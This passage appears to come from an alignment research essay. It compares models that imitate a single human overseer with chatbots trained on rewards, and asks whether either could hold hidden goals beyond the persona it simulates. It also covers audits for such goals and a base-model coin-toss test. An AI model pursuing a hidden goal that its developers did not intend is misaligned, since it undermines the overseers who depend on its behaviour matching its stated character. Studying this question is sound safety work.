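An imitator of one overseer would be easier to study than these chatbots in some ways. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* notes that post-training is thought to assemble the Assistant from fragments of many people's characters, whose values may be inconsistent and may include some that nobody intended. The overseer is one person, so her answers about bridges, budgets and complaints should all reflect the same values. A model trained only on those answers would contain fewer other characters that could be confused with her. But developers would probably start from a base model that has already learned to simulate thousands of people, so fragments of those people could remain.

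A larger difference between chatbots and pure imitators is that chatbots are also trained on rewards. If a chatbot pursues a goal that the Assistant wouldn't have, it may be simulating the Assistant incorrectly, or reinforcement learning may have added the goal. The second explanation doesn't apply to a pure imitator, so finding a separate goal in a chatbot is weak evidence that imitation alone would produce one. Failing to find one is somewhat more reassuring, because a chatbot has had all the opportunities to develop its own goal that prediction provides, plus those from reinforcement learning. But this holds only if the audit could have found such a goal, and only for predictors about as capable as the chatbot.

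The experiments on base models come closest to testing pure imitation. When Claude Sonnet 4.5's base model predicted coin tosses, it didn't favor the outcomes the Assistant would prefer. But it had never learned to be that Assistant, so the test couldn't reveal a different kind of goal. Researchers would need to run similar tests on a model that had learned only to imitate a particular person.

Such a model would also give them a better standard for comparison, because the overseer is a real person. They can ask her what she would do about the bridge, show her a new memo, and see whether she and the model change their answers in the same way. Nobody can do this with the Assistant, because it is a character that the developers are still inventing, and the only record of what it would do in a new situation is what the model writes.
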